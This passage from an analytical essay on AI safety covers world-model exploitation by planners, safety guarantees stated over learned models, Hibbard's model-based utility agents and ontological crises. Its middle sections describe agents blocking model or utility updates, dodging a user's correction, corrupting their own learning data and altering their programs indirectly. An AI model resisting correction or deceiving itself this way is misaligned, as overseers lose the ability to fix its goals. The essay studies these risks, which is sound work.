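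More recent measurements show that the problem persists in the kind of model V-JEPA 2-AC uses. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested published world models with their standard planners, executing the current best plan after every round of search. In one task, an agent has to go through a door in a wall to reach the place shown in a goal image. The plans' success rate on 148 problems rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even as the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

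They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent, and in two of these it failed on none. An engineer can measure this failure rate before relying on a planner.

Tian and colleagues also looked for signs that a plan would fail, but the predicted distance to the goal separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance. Checks for unfamiliar predictions did little better, because the planner had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like ordinary successes. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the loss on the wall task from 52 to 37 per cent, but did not change it on a task with a robot arm and a cube. In that task, the planner had combined ordinary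 actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

Much of the most striking failure, on the wall task, came from bad data. The planner exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the pictures, and a model retrained on corrected labels solved 82 per cent of the problems.

#### Whether exploitation is avoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when a planner can be safe from this problem. Let J_T(π) be the value of a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, in the real environment T, and let J_T′(π) be its value in the model T′. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

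J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In words, the first policy is better in reality but the second is better in the model. The paper proves that if an agent can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, every model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all policies have the same value. The result also holds for other large sets of policies. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety. With reward functions, by contrast, there is always some imperfect but safe substitute when the list is short.

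Under this strict definition, a model is exploitable even if the only two policies it ranks wrongly are both terrible, or differ only slightly, and a planner might never choose either. The theorem shows that an imperfect model almost always misranks some policies, but not that a planner will lose much as a result. The paper therefore also defines a weaker standard with a margin of tolerance, and shows that a planner can meet it by limiting how many steps it looks ahead.

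#### Remedies

Planning only a few steps ahead is the simplest remedy, because errors accumulate. If a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, a plan of 5 steps avoids error 95 per cent of the time, but a plan of 70 steps only about half the time. V-JEPA 2-AC often plans a single step ahead and limits each movement to about 13 centimetres, since larger movements were rare in its training data. But a system that plans only one step ahead can't take a detour. This is why V-JEPA 2-AC needed extra photographs for pick-and-place, and Assran and colleagues list long plans among its limitations.

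Another remedy is to train several models and penalise plans that they score differently. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has two models, and only one has the flaw about rugs. They score the trick at 1 and 0.2, so the average is 0.6 and each score is 0.4 away from it. If the robot subtracts that 0.4 from the average, the trick gets 0.2 and loses to a legitimate plan that both models score at 0.9. But the penalty can also reject better plans. An unfamiliar plan really worth 0.95, which the models score at 1 and 0.8, gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and also loses to the 0.9 plan.

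*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports this trade-off for a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the robot's policy earned more reward in the learned model but visited more states on which the models disagreed. A stronger penalty lowered the reward in the learned model and brought it closer to the reward in the simulator.

Using several models restores some of the hedging that Hibbard gave up when he chose the single most probable program, but only if the models make different mistakes. Models trained on the wall task's faulty labels would probably all make the same mistake.

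Other researchers reduce the reward when a prediction looks unreliable. *HaWMPO* (2026) multiplies the reward by 1 − αH, where H is an estimate of how far the imagined video departs from reality and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.5 and H = 0.8, a reward of 1 becomes 0.6. The estimate comes from another learned model, which may also have exploitable errors.

In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), a vision-language model judges from imagined videos whether a robot has succeeded. The researchers note that the robot's policy may find videos that look right but violate physics, which the model would wrongly classify as successes. To catch these, the system generates a second video and discards the attempt if the model classifies that one as a failure. This removes chance errors by the video generator but not errors that appear in both videos.

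Tian and colleagues check whether the movement in each plan matches the movement in the states predicted for it. A small network estimates the total movement between two successive predicted states. If the plan is to move 10 centimetres but the predicted states imply a movement of only 3, the plan gets a penalty. On the wall task, this raised the final success rate from 39 to 76 per cent and added at most about 3 per cent to planning time. Unlike the familiarity checks, this check uses the planned actions as well as the predicted outcome, so the planner can't avoid the penalty just by finding a prediction that looks good.

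Researchers can also correct the model as the agent changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, explains that a fixed model fails most often in situations that a changed policy visits. One system it describes, World-VLA-Loop, feeds the new policy's experience back into the model. Dreamer 4 instead keeps its agent in familiar situations by penalising it for straying too far from the behaviour it learned by imitating people. Updating the model reduces its errors but also changes what the designers defined the goal over.

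### Safety rules stated over a world model

Some researchers propose using a world model to make an AI system safe as well as capable. Yann LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA 2, calls his version objective-driven AI. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) says such systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In later slides, LeCun (2026) describes a system in which a world model predicts the outcome of a possible sequence of actions, a task objective scores that outcome, and guardrail objectives express the safety constraints. The system then searches for actions that accomplish the task within those constraints.

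LeCun argues that predicting consequences is itself a safety measure. Brown University (2026) reports his remark that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences might be dangerous. This is a fair point against systems that only react, but the guardrails apply to predicted outcomes, and the planner searches for plans that appear to satisfy them. If the model wrongly predicts that a fast movement will miss a person's hand, a guardrail against hitting people won't rule it out. A guardrail also needs a binding to something in the model that represents the person.

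The proposal is still at an early stage. V-JEPA 2-AC follows the basic plan, with a learned model and a search over actions, but its only objective is to match the photograph and its only constraint is a limit on the size of its movements. SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026) describes the launch of Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company LeCun now chairs, as a bet on world models instead of language models.

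*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets a higher standard by calling for three components: a world model, a safety specification that says which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee might be a proof that the system will meet the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than can really happen.

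The main difficulty is that, by definition, the guarantee holds only with respect to the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. The real chance of a disaster could then be as high as about 1 per cent, and a stronger proof wouldn't lower it. A cautious model helps, since a proof that covers too many outcomes still covers the real one. The proposal also allows a distribution over several world models. But a proof that starts from the models can't establish that the real world falls within what they allow, so somebody has to establish that separately.

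The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, but has since changed direction. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it had abandoned its selection of a team for the programme's second technical area, which covered machine learning. It widened the first area, which originally focused on assurance for controlling physical systems, to include software and hardware verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the third area was meant to demonstrate guarantees in real physical applications and will now focus on cybersecurity. The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis*, describes a toolkit that groups of AI agents could use to produce formally verified products quickly and at scale.

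This kind of guarantee is much easier to give for software than for a kitchen or a hospital. A program's designers can often write down exactly how it behaves, so, as with chess, they need neither a learned model nor a binding. The programme's new direction may produce useful guarantees, but it will provide less evidence about whether a safety rule can be stated reliably over a model that a machine has learned from the physical world.

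## Should the model be frozen or updated once utility depends on it?

An agent starts pursuing its goal with an imperfect model, because it has seen only a limited history and has had limited computing power to find a program that explains it. Errors in the model cause errors in the utility, so Hibbard wants the agent to keep improving the model and the utility as its history and computing power grow. But a new model can change what the agent is trying to achieve, and an agent that foresees the change may try to prevent it.

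### Three designs

Let h_m be the history up to the end of the learning stage, and λ(h_m) the program the agent chose then. Designers can deal with later learning in three ways:

- They can freeze the model, so that the agent uses λ(h_m) from then on for both prediction and utility.
- They can split the two jobs. The agent relearns its model for prediction but keeps λ(h_m) for computing utility.
- They can have the agent relearn the model and bind the utility function to the new one each time.

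Freezing the model fixes its program, but the agent can still update its beliefs about the current state of the world. A robot vacuum cleaner with a frozen model still updates its estimate of how dirty the kitchen is, but it can't revise the rules that connect brushing, dust and sensor readings. The advantage is that the designers can check the binding once and it stays as they checked it. Dreamer 4 froze its world model before training the agent on imagined games.

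An agent with a frozen model never recovers from a mistake in the model's rules. A robot that wrongly expects dust to vanish at the edge of a rug would have to explain any dust that came back out as new dust. A frozen model also becomes outdated as the world changes. Hibbard is most concerned about changes in human values, and asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

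Using a relearned model for prediction and the old model for scoring improves the agent's predictions without changing its goal. But the old model may draw the wrong conclusions from new actions and observations. Suppose a cleaning robot's relearned model correctly predicts that the dust goes under the rug, while the old model infers a clean floor from the same actions and sensor readings. Because the old model does the scoring, the robot still has no reason to remove the dust. Better predictions can even make things worse by helping the robot find rugs that will keep dust away from its sensor.

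The old model may also become unable to score the history. Hibbard's utility formula divides by the probability of the observations under the model. If the old model assigns zero probability to a reading and that reading occurs, the formula divides by zero. A model that allows for random errors in every reading avoids this, but it may treat accurate, unexpected readings as noise.

Relearning the model and rebinding the utility to it allows the utility to be defined using everything the agent has discovered. A better model may contain a match for a description that fitted nothing in the old one. But each rebinding could also produce a wrong match. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one wrong match in 100 rebindings is about 63 per cent. A later rebinding might correct the error, but the agent would act on the wrong match until then.

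Hibbard chooses this third design for his acting agent. In his conference paper, he says the agent should relearn its model periodically, perhaps at every time step. He also favours updating the values of the people whose ratings determine the utility, though he warns that letting the utility function evolve could be risky.

### How an update can reverse a goal

An agent that replaces its model without redefining its utility to fit the new model can pursue the opposite goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example using belief-based rewards. A model tracks whether the world is in state 1 or state 2, and stores 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1). The replacement model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The two models can predict equally well, because each uses its own numbers consistently.

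Suppose that state 1 is a clean floor, state 2 is a dirty floor, and the reward function pays the agent the first number in the pair:

| What the agent is 90 per cent sure of | Reward with the old model | Reward with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is clean | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The floor is dirty | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With the old model, the robot gains 0.8 by making the floor clean instead of dirty, but with the new one it gains 0.8 by making the floor dirty instead of clean, even though neither the world nor the reward function has changed. The paper calls this time-inconsistency, because the agent's present aims conflict with those of its later self. Both ordinary further training of the model and tampering by the agent can cause it.

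In this example, the designers could fix the problem by basing the reward on the second number. But with a neural network, they may have thousands of unlabelled numbers and no record of which ones have changed meaning. A partial change would also be harder to notice than a complete reversal, because the robot might keep most rooms clean and neglect one. The frozen and split designs avoid the problem because the reward function always reads the belief state of the model it was written for.

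### Agents that plan for the change and agents that ignore it

Suppose the robot's model will update tonight to the reversed numbers, and the robot can block the update by giving up 0.05 utility. Under today's model, cleaning tomorrow yields a utility of 0.9 and spreading dirt yields 0.1. Whether the robot blocks the update depends on how it expects to behave tomorrow.

A robot that takes time-inconsistency into account predicts that its later self will follow the new model. It expects a utility of 0.1 if the update goes ahead and 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 if it blocks the update, so it chooses to block. A robot that ignores time-inconsistency plans as if today's model would choose all its future actions. It expects 0.9 with or without the update, so it sees no reason to give up 0.05 to block it.

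*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states two general results. Claim 8 is that an agent that takes time-inconsistency into account may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model, as a way of earning reward. Claim 9 is that an agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no instrumental goal to influence its future models.

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning that the model and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. Claim 9 also depends on the agent assuming that its later selves will not treat their new models as evidence about the world. Otherwise, the agent could have a reason to influence a future model so that it carried more useful information.

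The fixed reward function matters because the agent could otherwise protect its aims without blocking updates to its model. If every change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function, the agent's later self will still pursue the same goal. Correct rebinding therefore weakens the motive to block updates but may not remove it, because the agent's present model may still predict that a later self with different beliefs will act badly. If the robot thinks that dust vanishes under rugs, it will think a later self that lifts every rug is wasting time, even though both want a clean floor.

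Privacy is easy to violate in practice. If engineers read the model to decide whether to shut the agent down, the model affects the world through them. The agent might then gain by changing the model to influence their decision. The paper describes a similar case in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

A motive to protect the model can be useful or harmful, depending on the update. Blocking the faulty update in the example would help the robot's owner, but the robot would also block an update that corrected a mistake. The paper illustrates this with a version of rocks and diamonds in which the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent gets the correct reward function if it passes a square where the user stands. An optimal agent that takes time-inconsistency into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one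 that ignores it doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

Which kind of agent is better therefore depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes to the agent's goal or about being unable to change it themselves. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency can be simpler to program because it doesn't need to predict how its later selves will behave. But it may waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds.

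Claim 9 doesn't make updates safe. An agent with no motive to interfere with an update also has no motive to keep the update system working, so it might break the system while doing something else. The claim also doesn't rule out ordinary training reversing the numbers.

The paper cites earlier analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent takes next, naturally account for time-inconsistency. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best next action by its current estimates, may naturally ignore it.

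### Which model judges the future

If an agent will relearn its model, its designers also have to decide which model scores the futures it is considering. Suppose the agent is choosing between an honest plan A and a plan B that distorts the data from which it will learn its next model:

| | Score by the present model | Score by the model relearned after the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
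| Plan B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

An agent that judges by its present model chooses A, while one that judges by the model it will have afterwards chooses B, even though its present model predicts that B will have a much worse result in the world. This is self-delusion again, but the second agent corrupts its model as well as its observations.

The agent may not need to fake its data, because it can choose tests that are likely to mislead it. Suppose two programs fit the agent's history. The "dirty" program has probability 0.52 and gives the floor a score of 0.2. The "clean" program has probability 0.48 and gives it a score of 0.9. In poor light, the sensor reads "clean" with probability 0.8 if the dirty program is right and 0.9 if the clean program is right.

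After a "clean" reading, the dirty program's weight is 0.52 × 0.8 = 0.416 and the clean program's is 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.432, so the agent switches to the clean program. Before the reading, though, the agent plans as if the dirty program were certain, so it expects a "clean" reading with probability 0.8. If it scores outcomes using its future model, its expected score after the reading is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, compared with 0.2 now. The agent therefore expects to gain 0.56 by taking a reading in poor light, without removing any dust.

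This is possible despite the earlier rule that an agent can't expect an observation to raise its belief on average. That rule holds only when the agent uses the same probabilities to predict the observation and to judge it, and here the agent predicts with one program and may judge with another. An agent that kept both programs and weighted them by probability would expect the same average score, about 0.54, before and after the test.

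Hibbard's formulas became clearer on this point over time. In the journal paper, Hibbard uses the same symbol h for the history from which the agent learns its model and the history it is judging. Read literally, the formula means that the agent judges a future history by the model learned from that same future history, which is the rule that favours plan B. In the conference paper, Hibbard separates the two histories. The agent learns its model from its present history h0 and uses that model to predict and score every future history h′. This is present-model evaluation, which favours plan A.

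However, present-model evaluation gives up an advantage of the future-model rule. Under that rule, the utility of a history h is always proc(λ(h))(h), where proc is the designers' procedure for turning a model into a utility function. Because this is a fixed function of the history, the agent and its later selves agree about what they are maximising. Hibbard makes a similar point about Dewey's proposal for an agent that learns which utility function in a pool is correct. The average of those functions, weighted by their probabilities given the history, is a single utility function that doesn't change.

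Under the present-model rule, the agent judges outcomes by its current model, which changes as it learns, so its aims can conflict over time. An agent that anticipates this may still distort its data to keep its current model from changing. For example, the robot could avoid the rugs where it would discover its mistake.

### Why an agent won't choose to change its utility function

Hibbard had a proof that seemed relevant to this problem. Proposition 4 in his journal paper, mentioned earlier in connection with the delusion box, concerns an agent that can rewrite its own program. At each step, the program π chooses an action a′ and a program π′ to run next. Hibbard defines the value of a program as

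v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao), summing over every observation o that might follow

The best program, π*, always picks the combination of action and next program with the highest value. The proposition is that π* always keeps itself as the next program. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some history h, taking action a′ and switching to a different program π′ is worth strictly more than any action followed by keeping π*. It is then worth more than taking the same action a′ and keeping π*.
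2. Each of those values is an average over the next observation, with the same probabilities. There must therefore be at least one observation o after which π′ is worth more than π*.
3. Call the resulting history h′. Both programs get the same utility u(h′) at that point and have the same discount factor γ, so the difference must come from what they choose next.
4. But π* by definition makes the most valuable choice after every history, so π′ can't make a better one.

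The proof relies on the three assumptions given earlier: a constant discount factor, a program that the environment can't read or alter, and no rewriting without a strict improvement. In the book's version, Hibbard also states that the agent must have enough computing power to evaluate the equations.

Hibbard makes relearning the model part of the agent's definition, so the agent does it automatically instead of choosing it for its expected utility. Otherwise the proposition would seem to imply that the agent never improves its model either, because the model is part of its program. Hibbard argues that an agent can't evaluate a better model by looking ahead with its existing one. If dust vanishes under rugs in the robot's model, the robot predicts a future in which this happens, and any model in which it doesn't looks like a mistake. The agent has to choose a better model by looking back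 at how well each candidate explains the history.

Hibbard treats updates to the utility function in the same way. In the conference paper, he notes that the proofs against self-modification don't apply to these updates, because the agent makes them whether or not its current utility function favours them. The proposition therefore doesn't rule out the updates, but it doesn't show that the agent will accept them either. Its reasoning suggests that the agent may not, because a later self with different aims can do no better by the current utility function than one with the same aims, and will usually do worse.

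### Motivated value selection

In his book, Hibbard recognises that an agent might act to remove the updates from its own definition. Its utility would then stay as inaccurate as it was when the updates stopped. He reports that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this "motivated value selection". Hibbard prefers to call it an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, because the problem extends beyond updates. For example, an agent that maximises utility subject to constraints has a reason to remove the constraints.

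Suppose the robot's current utility function assigns its later self 0.8 per step without the next update and 0.7 with it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the totals are 8 and 7, so the robot would give up as much as 1 unit of utility, the most it can earn in a single step, to stop the update. If it could stop the update without losing any utility, even a tiny difference would be enough reason to do so.

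The robot has this motive only if it foresees the change. A single-model agent doesn't plan for being wrong, so it may not anticipate a correction. It is more likely to anticipate a change that its designers announce in advance, or one that has happened regularly.

The journal paper already contained a simpler form of the problem. Hibbard suggested that a mature agent might alternate between pursuing its goal and following the training utility, switching based on the accuracy of its predictions. Such an agent could avoid further training by staying in familiar surroundings, where its predictions would remain accurate.

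Hibbard also found this conflict in his proposal for averaging people's ratings. Suppose three people would rate a future at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, giving an average of 0.63. If the agent's calculations left out people who were going to die, the third person's death would raise the average to 0.9, and the agent would have a reason to cause it. The designers could instead remove people only after they had died, through an automatic update between decisions. Hibbard says this wouldn't give the agent a motive to kill, but the update would conflict with the utility the agent was maximising. He prefers to keep the dead on the list with a rating of 0, which in this example would lower the average to 0.6.

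### Hibbard's answers

#### Separating the histories

In section 6.5 of the book, Hibbard rewrites the earlier formula, proc(λ(h_m))(h), as a two-argument utility function, u_proc(h_m, h), to make clear which history determines the model and which the agent is judging. If h_m stays fixed, so does the utility function, and the agent has no update to resist. But the new notation doesn't resolve the conflict if h_m moves forward each time the agent relearns the model. Hibbard later adds a third history to specify when people's values count, so that designers can update the model and the values separately. This prevents the agent from gaining within a single decision by altering the people who will do the rating, but moving the model history or the values history forward can still change the agent's aims.

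Hibbard's first proposed solution is to use his two-stage architecture to start with a more accurate utility function. The designers can give the observing agent a longer history and more computing power before the acting agent takes over. This makes large corrections less likely to be needed, but the acting agent still has a motive to resist any that are. It also can't prepare the agent for future changes in human values.

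#### Self-modelling agents

Hibbard considers the self-modelling agent in chapter 8 a better and more general solution. He originally wanted an agent to be able to judge the benefit of more computing power. An agent can't calculate everything it would work out with a larger computer, but it can learn from experience how its results improve as its resources grow. Researchers can similarly predict a chess program's rating from how far ahead it searches.

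The self-modelling agent learns the value of its actions from its own past, instead of calculating it by looking many steps into the future:

1. For each past action, it adds up the discounted utility of everything that has followed. It uses the model and the human values that it had just before the action, and scales the total to make short and long records comparable.
2. It writes these totals next to the actions, which gives it a second history made up of actions and their values.
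3. It finds the most probable program for predicting the values in this second history, using the same formula λ as before.
4. It takes the next action with the highest predicted value.

The agent has been updating its utility function, so the first step uses a different one for each past action. Hibbard argues that the agent therefore learns how its utility function evolves, not the function at one moment. The agent's definition no longer contains updates that conflict with the actions it has learned to value, so it has less reason to remove those updates.

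The equations only partly support this. The agent judges all the consequences of an action by the utility function it had just before that action, even though the function changes from one action to the next. If the robot had blocked an update in the past, its later behaviour would have continued to serve the old utility function, which would also determine the value in the record. With the numbers used above, the record would approach 8 for blocking the update and 7 for allowing it. If the robot learned to predict these values accurately, it would learn that blocking updates yields more utility. It might never learn this if it had never blocked an update, but then its safety would depend on its lack of experience.

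The design must also prevent the agent from raising its utility by changing people's values. For each action, Hibbard compares how people rate the consequences afterwards with how the same people would have rated them under the values they held before the action. If the increase in ratings violates a chosen condition, the agent records a value of 0 for the action. The strictest condition allows no increase at any later time. Of two looser conditions, one uses the average change and the other gives more weight to later changes.

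This filter would discourage the agent from making people easier to please, but it could also discourage the agent from educating them. Suppose a health campaign teaches people about a disease, and their rating of the campaign's results rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and stays there. The campaign fails all three conditions and gets a value of 0. Yet Hibbard expects a good AI system to improve education, and thinks this would change human values for the better. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agent caused the change. If people became more contented for their own reasons, the agent's actions just beforehand could also get a value of 0.

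#### Keeping the design intact

In section 8.7, Hibbard considers whether the self-modelling agent will remain true to its designers' intentions as it evolves. He acknowledges that he has no proof that it will, because the agent violates the assumptions behind his earlier proposition. It can only approximate the best action, and it doesn't evaluate actions by looking ahead at what its own program will do. It sometimes chooses actions at random to avoid being predictable. It is also a physical machine that its environment could damage or alter.

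He offers partial remedies. Besides delaying the acting stage until the agent is accurate enough, the designers can devote substantial resources to protecting the machine. They can deny the agent any action that directly edits its program. They can also give it tools for checking whether a proposed improvement is correct, so it can become more efficient without abandoning the original design.

But he doesn't want the designers to build in a drive for self-protection or more computing power. An agent with such a drive might treat people as threats or take resources from them. It should protect itself or gain computing power only when doing so increases its expected utility, which is supposed to reflect human values.

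Leaving out direct edits doesn't stop the agent from altering itself indirectly. For example, it could build another machine to modify its program. Hibbard accepts that no simple filter can exclude every plan of this kind, so the agent must have no motive to carry one out. His self-modelling equations don't guarantee the absence of such a motive, because they can still assign a higher value to preserving the current utility function.

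Making the agent ignore time-inconsistency would remove its motive to block an update more directly. The agent would plan as if its present utility function were going to determine all its future actions, so it would see no benefit in blocking the update. Designers could combine this with present-model evaluation, so that the agent also gained nothing by distorting the data for its next model. The agent would still waste some effort when its plans changed, and designers would still need a way to bind the utility function correctly to each new model.

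## What if the new model no longer contains what the utility was about?

When an update reversed the cleaning robot's goal, the new model still had a clean state and a dirty state. Only the order of the two numbers had changed, and someone who knew about the swap could easily have repaired the reward function. A deeper revision may produce a model with no clean or dirty state.

Hibbard's utility formula weights the score of each possible hidden history by its probability, so the scores still apply when only the probabilities change. Suppose the robot learns that its dust sensor is right 85 per cent of the time over a clean floor instead of 90. Every hidden history still includes a clean or dirty floor, so the robot can still score it. If the robot adopts a program with different hidden states, the old scores don't cover histories made up of those states.

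A model's ontology is the set of basic objects and states it uses to describe the world. An agent's ontology can change when it discovers new physics, but also when it finds a more compact way to describe familiar things. Suppose the robot's program tracks the dust on each square of the floor. The robot keeps searching and finds the rival program mentioned earlier, which is 20 bits shorter and predicts the same readings from the time since each square was last brushed. Under the prior 2^−|q|, the shorter program is about a million times as probable. The robot adopts it and loses the variable its utility depended on, even though it has learned nothing new about floors.

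### De Blanc's argument

An agent in this position faces an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc's agent starts with an ontology that its programmers understand, and they define its utility function on the states in that ontology. The agent later finds a more accurate ontology and switches to it. It now predicts the results of its actions in terms of the new states, but its utility function has values only for the old ones. The agent can't plan until it has translated its utility function, because planning requires it to compare the utilities of predicted results.

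His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. Its programmers then replace its ontology with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent no longer has anything from which to calculate the temperature.

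Physicists still use temperature in quantum theory, but they had to choose which part of the classical idea to keep. In classical physics, a body's temperature is proportional to the average energy of its atoms' motion, and two bodies left in contact end up at the same temperature. An agent could define temperature by either fact. In quantum physics the two definitions give different results, because the atoms of a solid keep some energy of motion even at absolute zero. Physicists kept the definition based on contact. The agent's old utility function gives it no reason to prefer that definition, since both gave the same answers in every case the old ontology could describe.

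De Blanc points out that a designer can avoid the problem by defining utility entirely on the agent's observations, as in AIXI, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the agent changes its ontology. He rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

Hibbard proposed his scheme for much the same reason. A model-based agent can have good reason to stay out of the delusion box, which a reward-seeking agent has a motive to use. But the model-based agent's utility may become undefined whenever it adopts a new ontology, such as a new theory of physics, and the reward-seeking agent doesn't have this problem.

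### The diamond maker

Soares uses the example of producing diamond, a goal that ought to be easy to define. The programmers have an atomic model of physics, so they label training examples with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They inspect the system's first world model and write a tool that finds the atoms in it. The system then develops nuclear physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may now find no carbon atoms in any outcome, however many diamonds it contains.

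An agent that weighs several models might not stop working at this point. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a probability of 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for worlds in which atoms are the basic objects after all. Such a world would have to explain the evidence for nuclear physics somehow. It might, for example, contain an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's sensors. With illustrative scores, the agent's choice looks like this:

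| Plan | Score if nuclear physics is right (0.999) | Score if atoms are basic (0.001) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a diamond factory | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Try to influence the hidden computer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0006 |

The agent abandons the factory, even though it is almost certain that the factory would make real diamonds. Further evidence for nuclear physics doesn't bring it back. If ε is the probability that atoms are basic, c is the constant score under nuclear physics, and U(a) is the score of plan a in the atomic world, the expected utility of the plan is

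(1 − ε) · c + ε · U(a)

The first term is the same for every plan, so the ranking depends only on U(a), however small ε becomes. The agent behaves as if it were certain that atoms were basic. Soares likewise says that the remaining probability of a world with hidden carbon atoms would dominate the system's actions.

A small penalty that applies under both theories would change the result. If each plan also lost 0.001 for the electricity shown on the agent's meter, neither plan would be worth starting, and the agent would do nothing.

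People would solve the problem by counting any nucleus with six protons as carbon. Soares says that a system should ideally be able to deduce this, but he knows of no general method. This solution also involves choosing to include the roughly 1 per cent of natural carbon nuclei that have seven neutrons instead of six. An atom scores only if it and its four neighbours all count as carbon, so excluding those nuclei would reduce an ordinary diamond's value by about 5 per cent. The agent might then put effort into purifying carbon when its designers wanted that effort to go into making diamonds. The training labels can't determine whether to include the heavier nuclei, because the atomic model had only one kind of carbon.

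### What Hibbard's agent would do

Hibbard's agent uses only its most probable model, so it ignores the remaining 0.001 probability and would not look for a hidden computer. It would treat nuclear physics as certain and run its binding procedure on a program made of protons, neutrons and electrons.

If the procedure finds no match, the agent may stall or, as Hibbard suggests, keep learning in case a better model contains one. More learning could help if the present model is too crude to contain the thing described. It is unlikely to help here, because the evidence has already ruled out models in which carbon atoms are basic, or made them very improbable. The agent could recover a match only by choosing a worse model because it suited the goal.

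If the procedure stalls, the designers at least learn that something has gone wrong, but it may instead find a wrong match. Suppose the designers described diamond by its structure, as a material in which each atom is bonded to four others of the same kind. The agent had seen diamonds but no silicon crystals when it learned its first model, so only diamond fitted the description. Its new model covers every element, including silicon, which forms crystals with the same structure. If the procedure settles ties by choosing the most common candidate in the Earth's crust, it will choose silicon. The agent will then make silicon crystals instead of diamonds, even though its model predicts their properties accurately.

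### The objection to the two-stage scheme

The objection to Hibbard's scheme is that learning the model first moves the difficulty of specifying a goal into the binding step, which the agent must solve again whenever it replaces the objects its utility was bound to.

The designers can run their binding procedure on the agent's first model, check what it selected and correct any mistakes, but they can't do this for a model that nobody has thought of yet. The procedure therefore has to work on a range of unseen models, which is a much stronger requirement than binding a description correctly once.

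Learning first helps somewhat, because Hibbard's agent may discard several poor ontologies before it has a utility function that they could disturb, whereas de Blanc's agent starts with a hand-written ontology. But there is no clear point at which an agent has finished learning about basic objects. Hibbard suggests waiting until prediction errors are small, and even a model with the wrong ontology can predict accurately. Nineteenth-century chemists, for instance, predicted many reactions successfully while treating atoms as indivisible.

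How hard the step is depends on the kind of revision. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one. Some revisions change the level of detail, as when subatomic physics replaces atomic physics. In the simplest of these, old objects reduce to new ones. In others, many different arrangements can realise the same thing. At the far end of the range, the two theories have no common measure. Other revisions keep the level of detail but change the context. A robot that knows what a pointing finger is may still need to learn that the gesture is neutral in one culture and insulting in another.

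Pärnpuu also discusses goals that turn out to be about nothing, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. The binding procedure may not distinguish this case from the diamond case, because it returns no match in both. But the agent should give up looking for the sister, whereas it should look for diamond under a new description. It therefore has to work out whether the thing is described differently in the new model or never existed. An agent that always gave up would abandon diamonds after learning nuclear physics, and one that always accepted the nearest match might decide that somebody else was the sister.

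*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* addresses Hibbard's scheme by name, and its example of the reversed numbers comes close to this objection. But both models in that example encode beliefs about the same underlying state. In an ontological crisis, the old and new models may share no list of states, so there may be no simple re-encoding between them.

The literature on ontological crises developed largely apart from Hibbard's work. De Blanc's paper came before Hibbard's scheme, and Hibbard's journal paper doesn't cite it. Soares credits de Blanc with introducing the ontology identification problem, and discusses Hibbard only for Hibbard's 2001 proposal about recognising happy faces.

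### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard writes in the journal paper that people probably keep learning their models indefinitely, and that in such cases the match between a description and the model may change. He responds that designers who understand the physical world can write descriptions "flexible enough to match structures in the agents' learned environment models". The agent can then match the same descriptions again after each revision of its model.

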